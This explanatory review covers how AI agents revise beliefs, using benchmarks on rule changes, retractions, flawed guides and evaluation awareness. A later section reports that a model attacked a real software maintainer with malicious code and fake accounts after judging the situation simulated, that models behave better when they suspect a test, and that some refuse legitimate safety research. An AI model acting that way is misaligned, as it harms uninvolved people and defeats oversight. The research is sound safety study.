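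Ríos-García and colleagues are sceptical that better scaffolds can solve the problem. In their statistical model of success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, this helped only when the agents received nearly the whole run. However, their two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model issued its commands, so the small effect doesn't rule out that scaffolds could help if they required agents to record or use beliefs.

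A model can give accurate probabilities and still not use them to make decisions. In Igoe and colleagues' benchmark, the models overreacted to evidence, but their probabilities moved in the right direction on average. The researchers then had models choose which experiment's result to see next. When asked directly, a model they had trained to give accurate probabilities chose no better than models without that training. When a program instead used a trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty most, its first choice provided 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 for any model asked directly.

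A trained model's probabilities also determined those scores, which may have favoured the calculation. The program was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 when measured by how quickly belief moved towards the true answer. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the agent to act on its estimates. For the postcode agent, a separate program could prompt the agent after each failure to estimate the probability of an outage, and stop the job when the estimate passes a fixed threshold.

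## What happens when the rule changes or support is withdrawn

A fixed threshold suits a service that breaks once and stays broken. The postcode agent would have a harder job if it had three lookup services and the one that worked kept changing. Each time, it would have to drop a routine that had just been working. Psychologists have tested people on this problem since the 1940s, and researchers now give agents a version of the test. In other experiments, researchers withdraw the reason for an answer but leave enough other evidence to support the answer, then check whether the model keeps it.

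### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches each new card to one of four cards on the table by the colour, shape or number of its symbols. Only one of these attributes counts at a time, and the player has to work out which one from being told "correct" or "incorrect" after each match. After a run of correct matches, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. A player who keeps using the old rule after it stops working is perseverating. Psychologists also count how often a player abandons a rule that still works, which they call failure to maintain set.

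Early chat models did badly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo got 25.1% of matches right after the rule changed from colour to shape. Guessing among four cards would do about as well, so the score doesn't show whether the model kept matching by colour or stopped following any rule.

Later models do much better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many as the people. The four models' errors were mostly perseverative, unlike the people's.

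After each rule change, even an ideal player makes about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show rigidity. On the first card after the change, the player can't know about it and follows the old rule, which counts as a perseverative error. Two rules then remain, and the player tries the wrong one half the time.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that the best of ten models matched or beat 11 people when the cards were described in words. Weaker models struggled with pictures of the cards and made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They stopped following it or returned to one that feedback had shown was wrong.

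### Tools that silently stop working

A player in a card-sorting test knows that finding the rule is the whole task. An agent at work is trying to do something else, and its tools usually behave the same way from one hour to the next. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a test for this situation. (This is a different Ye from the lead author of the off-by-one study.)

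The agents arranged meetings using three interchangeable groups of lookup tools, A, B and C. Only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other two returned only a failure message. The tool descriptions didn't indicate which group worked. In a full run of 90 turns, group A worked for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. At turn 41, Ye continued copies of the same session in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. Ye did the same at turn 66 with the copies in which the working group had changed.

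The copies in which nothing changed serve as controls. They have the same history as the others up to the split, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the change.

Ye measures accuracy by the share of lookup calls that go to the working group. If s₁ is that share after the first change, s₂ the share after turn 40 and s₃ the share after turn 65, then

set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

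Runs that stop at turn 65 use only the first two shares. Because the shares are multiplied, a low share in one stretch makes the whole score low, and so does regularly calling several groups. If an agent calls one tool from the working group and one from another group on every turn, each of its three shares is 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.125. Yet it can complete every request, because a turn counts as complete if at least one lookup call reaches the working group, the agent uses the necessary supporting tools, and it takes no forbidden action. A second agent might call only the working group in half its runs and only broken groups in the rest. Its average accuracy would be 0.5, but it would complete only half the requests.

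The real results include both patterns. The table compares copies of the same sessions over turns 41 to 65, with accuracy also reflecting the first change:

| Model | Accuracy if B kept working | Accuracy if C took over | Requests completed if B kept working | Requests completed if C took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
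| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini had almost the same accuracy after C became the working group, but GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many requests. It called all three groups on 51% of turns and left out the working group on only 13%, whereas Gemini left it out on 57%. In the controls, GPT-5.5 and MiMo had low accuracy even when the working group stayed the same, so a low score by itself isn't evidence of failure to adapt. Calling several groups takes more time and may run into usage limits, but it protects an agent against a breakdown it hasn't noticed.

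All four models did better when A came back than when C took over. This may be partly because some agents had never stopped using A. In one DeepSeek run, the agent chose A at the start and ignored the changes to B and then C. At turn 41 it tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", and drafted an email with a time from a time-zone tool. It did much the same on every remaining turn of that stretch.

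An agent can only perseverate with a routine it has adopted, so Ye checked which runs had settled on B, meaning that at least 80% of calls just before turn 41 went to B. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the agents in these runs later failed to call C, they nearly always went back to B, as perseveration would predict. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs. It had trouble forming a routine at all, so a remedy for perseveration might do little for it.

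Ye suspected that the bare failure messages were too vague, so reran one of the schedules with a message stating that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.05, compared with 0.06 before, and DeepSeek's also barely changed. The clearer message showed no sign of helping, though only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs received it.

### What a policy prompt changed

Instructions about strategy had a much larger effect on two of the models. Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The accuracies below are averages over all nine schedules, from 16 runs without the instructions and 8 with them. The last two columns give the share of turns on which the agent missed the working group when that group was C.

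| Model | Accuracy without the policy | Accuracy with it | Missed C without the policy | Missed C with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 improved less than the jump from 0.14 to 0.86 suggests. Mixing groups had kept its accuracy low while it was completing most requests, and the policy forbids mixing them. But the policy also stopped it from missing C, so some of the improvement was real. The two models that responded also score higher on a general index of capability, although four models are too few to establish a link.

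The policy suits this test because a working tool never fails. The postcode agent's service sometimes returns "no match" when nothing is wrong, so that agent would need to wait for a second or third failure before switching.

Tool descriptions can also change an agent's routine. In another of Ye's settings, agents could call five groups of cloud-storage tools. GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the groups were described as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were described as rival providers. Its accuracy rose from zero to 0.28. Gemini also went from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it often settled on a group that didn't work.

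### Recognising a failure and finding another way

An agent that knows a tool has failed still has to find a replacement. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) studies how well agents do this when the failure is easy to recognize. The agents answered questions about databases by searching a library of 4,450 functions and calling the right ones. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent called a function that would solve the question, the researchers could disable it and return a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

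Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71% of the questions when nothing was disabled and 41% when its first route was blocked. GPT-4o fell from 61% to 38%. In more than half of the failures, the functions the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the model, the right function appeared but the agent never used it. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since even Gemini missed 29% of the questions when nothing was disabled.

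The number of functions to choose from made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the search and gave Qwen2.5 72B only the three functions relevant to a question, blocking its first route reduced accuracy only slightly. With 81 functions, its accuracy with a blocked route was below 40%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment shows why a clear error message may not be enough: it identifies the broken function, but the agent still has to find the replacement.

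A change can also come from the user. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing code projects. About 60% of the way through, the user added or dropped a requirement, or corrected a mistake in the request. The researchers also ran each task without this change and judged the result by what the user finally wanted.

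Corrections gave the clearest evidence that agents used the new information. Most models almost never succeeded without the correction, but Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on more than half the tasks within about 15 actions of receiving it. For all six models, success rose quickly over the first ten actions after an interruption and then levelled off. The comparison doesn't show how the agents would have done with the complete request from the start, so the remaining failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks as much as to poor adaptation.

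On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without an added requirement, it produced about 2,600 more tokens when it received the requirement, but took only about one more action. It evidently registered the requirement and tried to replan, but didn't find a plan that worked.

### When the reason goes but the answer stays

Agents that were never told that a requirement had been dropped still succeeded fairly often, because the original plan could remain good enough. Similarly, when someone withdraws one reason for a conclusion, another reason may still support it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models recognise this.

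In their simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. It should choose whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model correctly chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the matching case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change:

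| | Before the withdrawal | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| B has the highest score | B, because of priority | B, because of score |
| A has the highest score | B, because of priority | A, because of score |

All ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A model that always switched to the best of the other candidates would score 100% on the changing cases and 0% on the staying cases, and one that always repeated its first answer would do the reverse. The models were much closer to always switching. Their main error was therefore over-revision, which is dropping an answer that the evidence still supports, rather than perseveration, which is keeping a routine after the evidence for it has gone. *DeltaLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, calls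 these errors over-flip and inertia, and found that models of similar size could differ in which one they made.

Withdrawing a statement is different from denying it. Taking back "B has priority" means only that B no longer gets special treatment, but in their written reasoning some models seemed to exclude B altogether and compare the other two candidates. This can't explain every error, and the researchers caution that such examples don't reveal the underlying process.

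Individual models varied widely around these averages. When the answer should stay the same, Llama-3.1-8B got 91% right, Qwen3-4B 29%, and the larger Qwen3-14B 17%. All ten models had open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models. Two tests of logical inference showed the same imbalance, but models often got the first question wrong in these tests, which makes their later errors harder to interpret. The average imbalance was reversed in a task about tracking how a situation changes over time.

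Brief written reasoning raised accuracy on the staying cases of the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5% and hardly affected the changing cases. Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence before answering raised accuracy on the staying cases by 8.6 percentage points, but the gain averaged only 3.2 points across all four tasks. Training worked much better on the candidate task, where Qwen3-14B got 99.8% of the staying cases right after 1,000 examples. But training on that task raised accuracy on the staying cases in the other three by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may have learned how to answer this kind of question but little about re-examining evidence.

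### How far a revision spreads

A model can also over-revise conclusions that nobody has questioned. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that a model handles inputs it treats as alike through a shared internal component, which they call a lifted state, so that what it learns about one input extends to the rest. If one input turns out to be an exception, what the model learns from it would then extend to inputs it doesn't apply to.

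Suppose a model labels numbers, and a state that responds to even numbers pushes it towards the label "positive". The state's contribution is its value multiplied by how strongly the number activates it:

contribution = activation × value

If 14 activates the state at 0.9, 16 activates it at 0.8 and the value is +10, the contributions are +9 and +8. The model then learns that multiples of 4 are "negative". Changing the value to −10 corrects 16, whose contribution becomes −8. But it also changes the contribution for 14 to −9, which should have stayed positive. To change only 16, the model has to make 16 activate the state less strongly or counteract it with another component.

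Park and Choi tested seven models on a task like this. The models first saw examples in which multiples of 2 and 5 were positive and multiples of 3 were negative. These examples included no multiples of 4, which the models generally labelled positive too. The researchers then added examples showing that multiples of 4 were negative, along with more examples of the original rules. Most models learned the exception but got worse on other even numbers, which should have stayed positive. They also got worse on multiples of 5, but usually by less, so a general shift towards "negative" can't explain the whole effect. The pattern appeared both when the researchers retrained the models and when they only put examples in the prompt.

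This is weak evidence for lifted states. The argument about activations holds for any shared component, but nobody has located one in these models. A simpler explanation is that some groups are easier to tell apart than others. Park and Choi excluded numbers that belonged to more than one group, so every multiple of 5 in the test ended in 5, and the last digit was enough to distinguish it from a multiple of 4. Other even numbers can end in the same digit as a multiple of 4, so a model that relied on the last digit would confuse them. The task was also artificial, with only 32 training examples at each stage.

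The hypothesis suggests how a model could make the opposite mistake and revise a fact but not the conclusions that follow from it. If changes spread through shared states, a conclusion that depends on a different state may not change. The postcode agent could accept that the service broke at row 200 and switch to another, but leave the next 50 rows marked as misspelt. Park and Choi's experiment doesn't test this, since it found revisions that spread too far but none that stopped too soon. For now, having an agent list and recheck the results that relied on a failed tool is safer than assuming that one correction will reach them all.

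### Too rigid and too pliable

The same model can make both kinds of error. Park and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on two of their tasks, before any extra training, are an example:

| Task | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 29% | 100% | 65% |
| Tracking a changing situation | 74% | 51% | 63% |

The averages are almost equal, but the model gave up too many correct answers on the first task and missed about half of the changes it needed to make on the second. Some of the second task's errors may come from the model losing track of the situation, which would need a different remedy. A model can also make both kinds of error on a single question. Gemma 3 12B overreacted to advice that disagreed with it but stuck too closely to answers it could see. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o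 and o1-preview too.

A single steerability score can therefore mislead developers. Making Qwen3-4B more likely to change its answers on every task might help it track situations, but it could not improve its results on the candidate task and could lose the correct answers it still keeps there. Park and colleagues steered models with vectors derived from instructions to reassess the evidence. Steering at some layers improved both kinds of case, while steering at others improved one and worsened the other.

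## How a model decides what an anomaly means

A model that changes its answers too readily on one task and too slowly on another has to work out which cases call for a change. This is hard because one observation can have several explanations, and each requires a different response.

Suppose an agent is preparing a company's travel report and opens the taxi bills for March. The Leeds office has 12 staff and usually spends about £4,000 a month on taxis. According to the file, it spent £410,000.

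| Explanation | What could have happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The download corrupted a cell | Download the file again |
| Mistake | Someone exported pence and labelled them pounds | Check the invoices, correct the figure and report the correction |
| Changed world | The office won a contract to drive patients to hospital | Keep the figure and revise the forecast |
| New rule for the task | From March, head office charges the whole company's taxis to Leeds | Apply the new rule from March and leave earlier months alone |
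| Test | Someone planted the figure to see whether the agent would query it | Query it |
| Manipulation | A fraudster padded the bill and hopes the agent will approve it | Withhold payment and alert someone |

The figure is surprising whichever explanation is true, but it supports an explanation only if that explanation made it more likely. Dividing it by 100 gives £4,100, a normal figure for a month. Confusing pence with pounds would make a normal month's figure 100 times too large, whereas under a hospital contract the match would be a coincidence. The invoices could rule out several of the other explanations.

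### Revising an old schema or starting a new one

Latent-cause inference is a theory of how an observer chooses between changing an existing schema and creating a new one. A latent cause is a hidden situation in which certain events tend to occur together. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman et al., 2017) applies the idea to animal learning. In this account, an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone may infer a new cause when the shocks stop. It then learns a second association and keeps the first, whereas in older theories it unlearns the first.

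The observer needs a prior probability for each cause. In the version that *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* uses, this comes from a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. In its basic form, after n observations, of which cause k explained n_k:

P(existing cause k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new cause) = α / (n + α)

A larger α makes the observer more likely to infer new causes. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine these priors with how well each cause predicts the latest observation.

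Suppose the agent has seen 24 ordinary monthly bills and α is 1, so a new cause has a prior probability of 4%. If the March bill is 10 times as likely under a new cause as under the old one, that probability rises to 29%. If the bill is 100 times as likely, the probability rises to 81%. The agent therefore mostly revises its old schema after a moderate surprise and mostly forms a new one after a large surprise. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains that an observer can treat both causes as possible, each with its own probability.

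Experiments with fear support this account. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), making the shocks that followed a tone gradually rarer kept the fear from returning, but ordinary extinction did not. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), rats showed a similar benefit when the shocks became gradually weaker. The proposed explanation is that small surprises update the original memory, while a sudden change creates a new one and leaves the original intact. Even in animals, latent-cause models don't explain every result, such as the form of memory erasure described in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026).

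An agent that always revises its old schema can end up with a belief that is wrong under every explanation in the table. For example, if it averages the March bill with the previous 24, it will forecast about £20,000 a month for Leeds. The theory also suggests that an agent would more easily mistake false figures for ordinary variation if they were introduced in small steps rather than in one large jump, though these experiments don't show that language models behave this way.

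### Guidance that no longer fits

Agents often work from a manual or an example, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, tested both cases with a benchmark called MIRAGE. In some tasks they put false details in the guide, and in others they left the guide alone and changed the environment, for example by closing a road. Every task remained solvable. These are the success rates for people and for GPT-4.1 mini on two kinds of task:

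| Guide | Navigation: people | Navigation: model | Dungeon game: people | Dungeon game: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 85% | 61% | 70% |
| False details | 72% | 72% | 44% | 12% |
| Environment changed | 78% | 65% | 78% | 42% |
| None | 44% | 30% | 33% | 16% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that people generally cope with imperfect guidance and agents don't. The game results fit this, since the model did worse with a false recipe for a weapon than with no guide. The navigation results fit less well, because false details lowered people's success rate by 24 percentage points and the model's by only 13. Only five people took part, so their rates are rough estimates, and the models were mostly small and are now old.

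The agents failed in two different ways. In one task, the agent had a manual, written in summer, with an instruction to turn left at some green firs and red bushes. It was now winter, and the agent saw firs and bushes covered in snow. It misread the change as a sign that it hadn't reached the landmark yet and walked on. In another task, the agent had a guide with an instruction to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent saw that the guide had failed but still followed it, refusing to buy corn it found in the store because, according to the guide, corn came from the farm.

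A flawed guide is usually still better than none. On a copy of Reddit, GPT-4o completed 87% of tasks with a correct guide, 11% with no guide, and 35% to 56% with various flaws in the guide or the site. The agent therefore needs to work out which part of the guide has failed instead of discarding the whole guide, much as the taxi agent has to decide whether one cell, one month or the whole file is unreliable.

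### Evidence and drift

Beliefs can also change without justification. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tries to separate this drift from revision caused by evidence. Its benchmark contains 2,400 simulated conversation histories between a user and a model, each with 10 to 50 sessions. After each session, the model estimates the user's views on a topic. Some sessions introduce new evidence, and others contain only conversational pressure.

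Their most useful measure is the share of sessions with evidence after which the model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.42. This single steerability score doesn't show the two shares used to calculate it.

Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off between tracking real changes of view and resisting drift. The trade-off is doubtful because their formula for resisting drift compares the direction of the model's change with that of the user's. If the user's view doesn't change, the comparison gives zero and the model gets a perfect score, however far its estimate has moved. The two scores also tended to rise together across the seven models, with GPT-4o as the main exception.

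The benchmark tested how well models from 2024 follow someone else's beliefs. The distinction still applies to a model's own conclusions, including the conclusion that it is being tested.

### From a pizza topping to a real developer

In March 2024, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on unrelated subjects, such as programming and start-ups. The model found the sentence and said that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. Its suspicion of a test was correct and came from a real anomaly. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario.

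In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a similar conclusion about real people while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it on a hacking exercise. The model tried to attack the maintainer of a public software project who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, while describing the people involved as "personas". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

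In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined what part this belief played. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, made just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they asked the model about the situation, and in others they let it continue with simulated tools that couldn't reach anyone.

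After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's stated interpretation changed long before its behaviour did, much as Llama's stated estimates differed from its coin-toss predictions.

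### Which cues suggested a test

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Some examples are:

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Human developers who use Claude for coding have such files |
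| Computers on the exercise network looked up common outside services | 86% | Nothing connected the lookups to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers' profiles do |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Most of these cues are not anomalies. Developers commonly use AI tools, for example. Some of the arguments start from the task instead. The argument is that because other routes were blocked, this one must be intended, so the person it leads to must be part of the exercise.

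All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 continue the task, and the model gave that conclusion more often as it worked, although the evidence didn't support it. This is drift in the model's own belief. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks, but they couldn't check this because they had no details of the training.

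A simpler explanation is that the model thought it very likely from the start that everyone was simulated, because it was in a hacking exercise, where simulated people are common. That could explain its conclusion, but not why it treated neutral facts as strong evidence for it. The researchers also knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have found it harder to notice bad arguments for that view.

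In other incidents, the model was misinformed about its situation. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude was told during an evaluation partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Any sign that the outside world was real was then an anomaly, and Claude had reason to explain it away because of its instructions.

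### True dates that look false

The argument from the date comes from a conflict between what a model is shown and what it learned in training. The gene-name experiment showed that familiar names can outweigh the data in front of a model. A recent date creates the same kind of conflict because a model's training data stop some time before people start using the model. A file dated June 2026 can look like it came from the future to a model that has read little or nothing from 2026.

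Any model in use will meet dates and events later than its training, so their absence from its training data is almost no evidence about whether they are real. A real computer in mid-2026 shows 2026, while the designer of a simulation could choose any year, so seeing that date is weak evidence that the surroundings are real.

In about 1% of answers, the model made a stranger version of this argument. It noticed that GitHub and other sources all agreed on the year and took their agreement as a sign of a well-made simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. If a model treats both agreement and disagreement between sources as evidence of a simulation, no observation can correct its belief that it is in one.

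These rates come from a hacking exercise that could plausibly have been a simulation. They show that a recent model can treat a true date as a sign of fabrication, but not how often models reject true news in ordinary work. An office agent making this error would probably "correct" a new tax rate or a new chief executive's name to the old one it learned in training.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

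Mythos 5 used its suspicion that its surroundings were simulated to justify attacking. When models suspect instead that someone is testing their conduct, they tend to behave well, because such a test is designed to catch attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in a larger test of 100 simulated hacking challenges where the model could attack an uninvolved outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs while working, but when asked afterwards what the purpose was, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. Newer Claude models attacked far less and suspected a test of their conduct far more often, so the researchers can't tell whether these models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.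 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still went beyond the limits of its task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed increased signs of evaluation awareness, according to OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the model), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

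The subject of a scenario can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher when the scenario involved resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy or discovering unethical information. Such scenarios are typical of safety tests, so a model may recognise a test even after all the odd details have been removed.

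The suspicion also arises outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation.

An agent doesn't have to settle whether an anomaly is a test before it acts. Suppose the taxi agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the £410,000 bill is a test and a 5% chance that it is real and fraudulent. Approving the bill would then carry an expected loss of £20,500. Messaging the finance department costs almost nothing and is also the right response if the bill is a test.

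### What developers ask models to do

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers several of these cases. It rules out a few actions completely, such as helping to create biological weapons. If someone presents a compelling argument for one of these actions, or Claude comes up with one itself, Claude may admit that the argument is interesting and plausible but should still decline. When a task runs into obstacles, Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and should consider what would be at stake if it were real. By that standard, Mythos 5 failed even if it sincerely believed that its situation was unreal.

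The rule that a compelling argument should raise suspicion makes sense for a small set of disastrous actions, because manipulators have a strong incentive to produce good arguments for them and there is almost never an honest reason to take them. It would be a bad rule for ordinary facts. An agent that became more suspicious of the invoices the better they explained the taxi bill could never correct its report.

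Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, quoted text, attached files and tool results have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions it finds in them as information. A user can give them authority, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a file. Anthropic's constitution takes the same approach to instructions in an email that a user shares.

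An agent that treats an instruction as information still takes it into account. Suppose the taxi file contains a note that amounts are in pence from March, and another instructing AI assistants to approve the bill without review. The agent can check the first note against the invoices and use it if it is true. The second doesn't give the agent permission to approve anything, but its presence is some evidence of fraud and is worth reporting.

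### The cost of suspicion

Warnings that a source may be unreliable can make a model doubt sources that are fine. Fu and colleagues told agents what kind of flaw to expect in their guide and showed them an example of recovering from it. In cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing, the warning raised the success rate from 48% to 60%. When the guide was correct, the success rate fell from 65% to 58%, because agents second-guessed accurate instructions. At those rates, the warning raises overall success only if more than about 37% of guides have the flaw. On navigation tasks, the warning didn't help with any of the flaws tested, and agents told to expect a wrong number of steps did slightly worse.

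Suspicion can also get in the way of legitimate work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that some models often refused legitimate AI safety research tasks. Not every refusal comes from suspicion, but research on how models misbehave can easily look like an attempt to make them misbehave.

The most serious drawback of a suspicious model is that it may reject a true correction. The section with the instruction not to attack was accurate, but Mythos 5 sometimes acted against it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would usually put such a limit in the system or user prompt, which carries more authority than a summary of earlier work. A model doesn't need to verify every correction to the same standard. Obeying a forged message to stop attacking someone or to hold a payment usually just delays the work, while obeying a forged message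 to proceed may do damage that no one can undo. An agent can therefore reasonably accept a request to stop on weaker evidence than a request to proceed, although an attacker who only wants to delay the work could exploit that.

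## How a model detects disturbances in its own state and words

A forged message reaches a model as text from outside, which the model can check against other text. People can also interfere more directly. Anyone with access to the network can steer the model's activations while it runs. Others can often still use a prefill, which is text they put in the model's own turn of a conversation. For example, the postcode agent might find a claim in its own turn that the lookup service is fine, although it never wrote that. Researchers have tested whether models can detect either kind of interference, and whether those that do also resist it.

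### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could report a change to their own activations. For each of 50 random words, such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a steering vector for the concept.

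Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the response. Control trials had no added vector. The prompt was the same on all trials, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading it.

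A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a steered model can notice its own odd output. In one failed trial, the model first denied detecting anything, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so a report was strong evidence of an injection. Sometimes the concept affected the answer without being reported, as when the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

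It is easier to explain how a model names an injected concept than how it detects the injection. A vector for "dust" makes the word "dust" more probable, so a model that has already written "the thought is about" will tend to write it next. But the vector doesn't directly make "yes, I detect something" more probable. To give that answer only when there is an injection, the model has to compute whether its activations fit the rest of the context.

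The result doesn't come from injections pushing the model towards "yes" whatever the question. When Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", "yes" answers did not increase. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result either. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model succeeded on only 9 of 100 trials.

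The prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the concept. A model that can report an injection when told to look for one may rarely do so in ordinary use.

### Evidence against a single direction

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At their main setting, the model reported an injection on about 39% of trials, with no false alarms. Another model judged the responses.

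Some concepts were much easier to detect than others. The model reported "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. One explanation is that a single direction in the activations drives the answer "yes", and the vector for "trees" happens to point along it. Macar and colleagues tested this by splitting the concepts into an easy group and a hard group and finding the direction that separated their averages. They then divided each vector into its component along that direction and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time with a vector from the other group:

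| Concepts | Detected normally | After swapping the component | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 39% | 44% |
| Hard | 9% | 34% | 33% |

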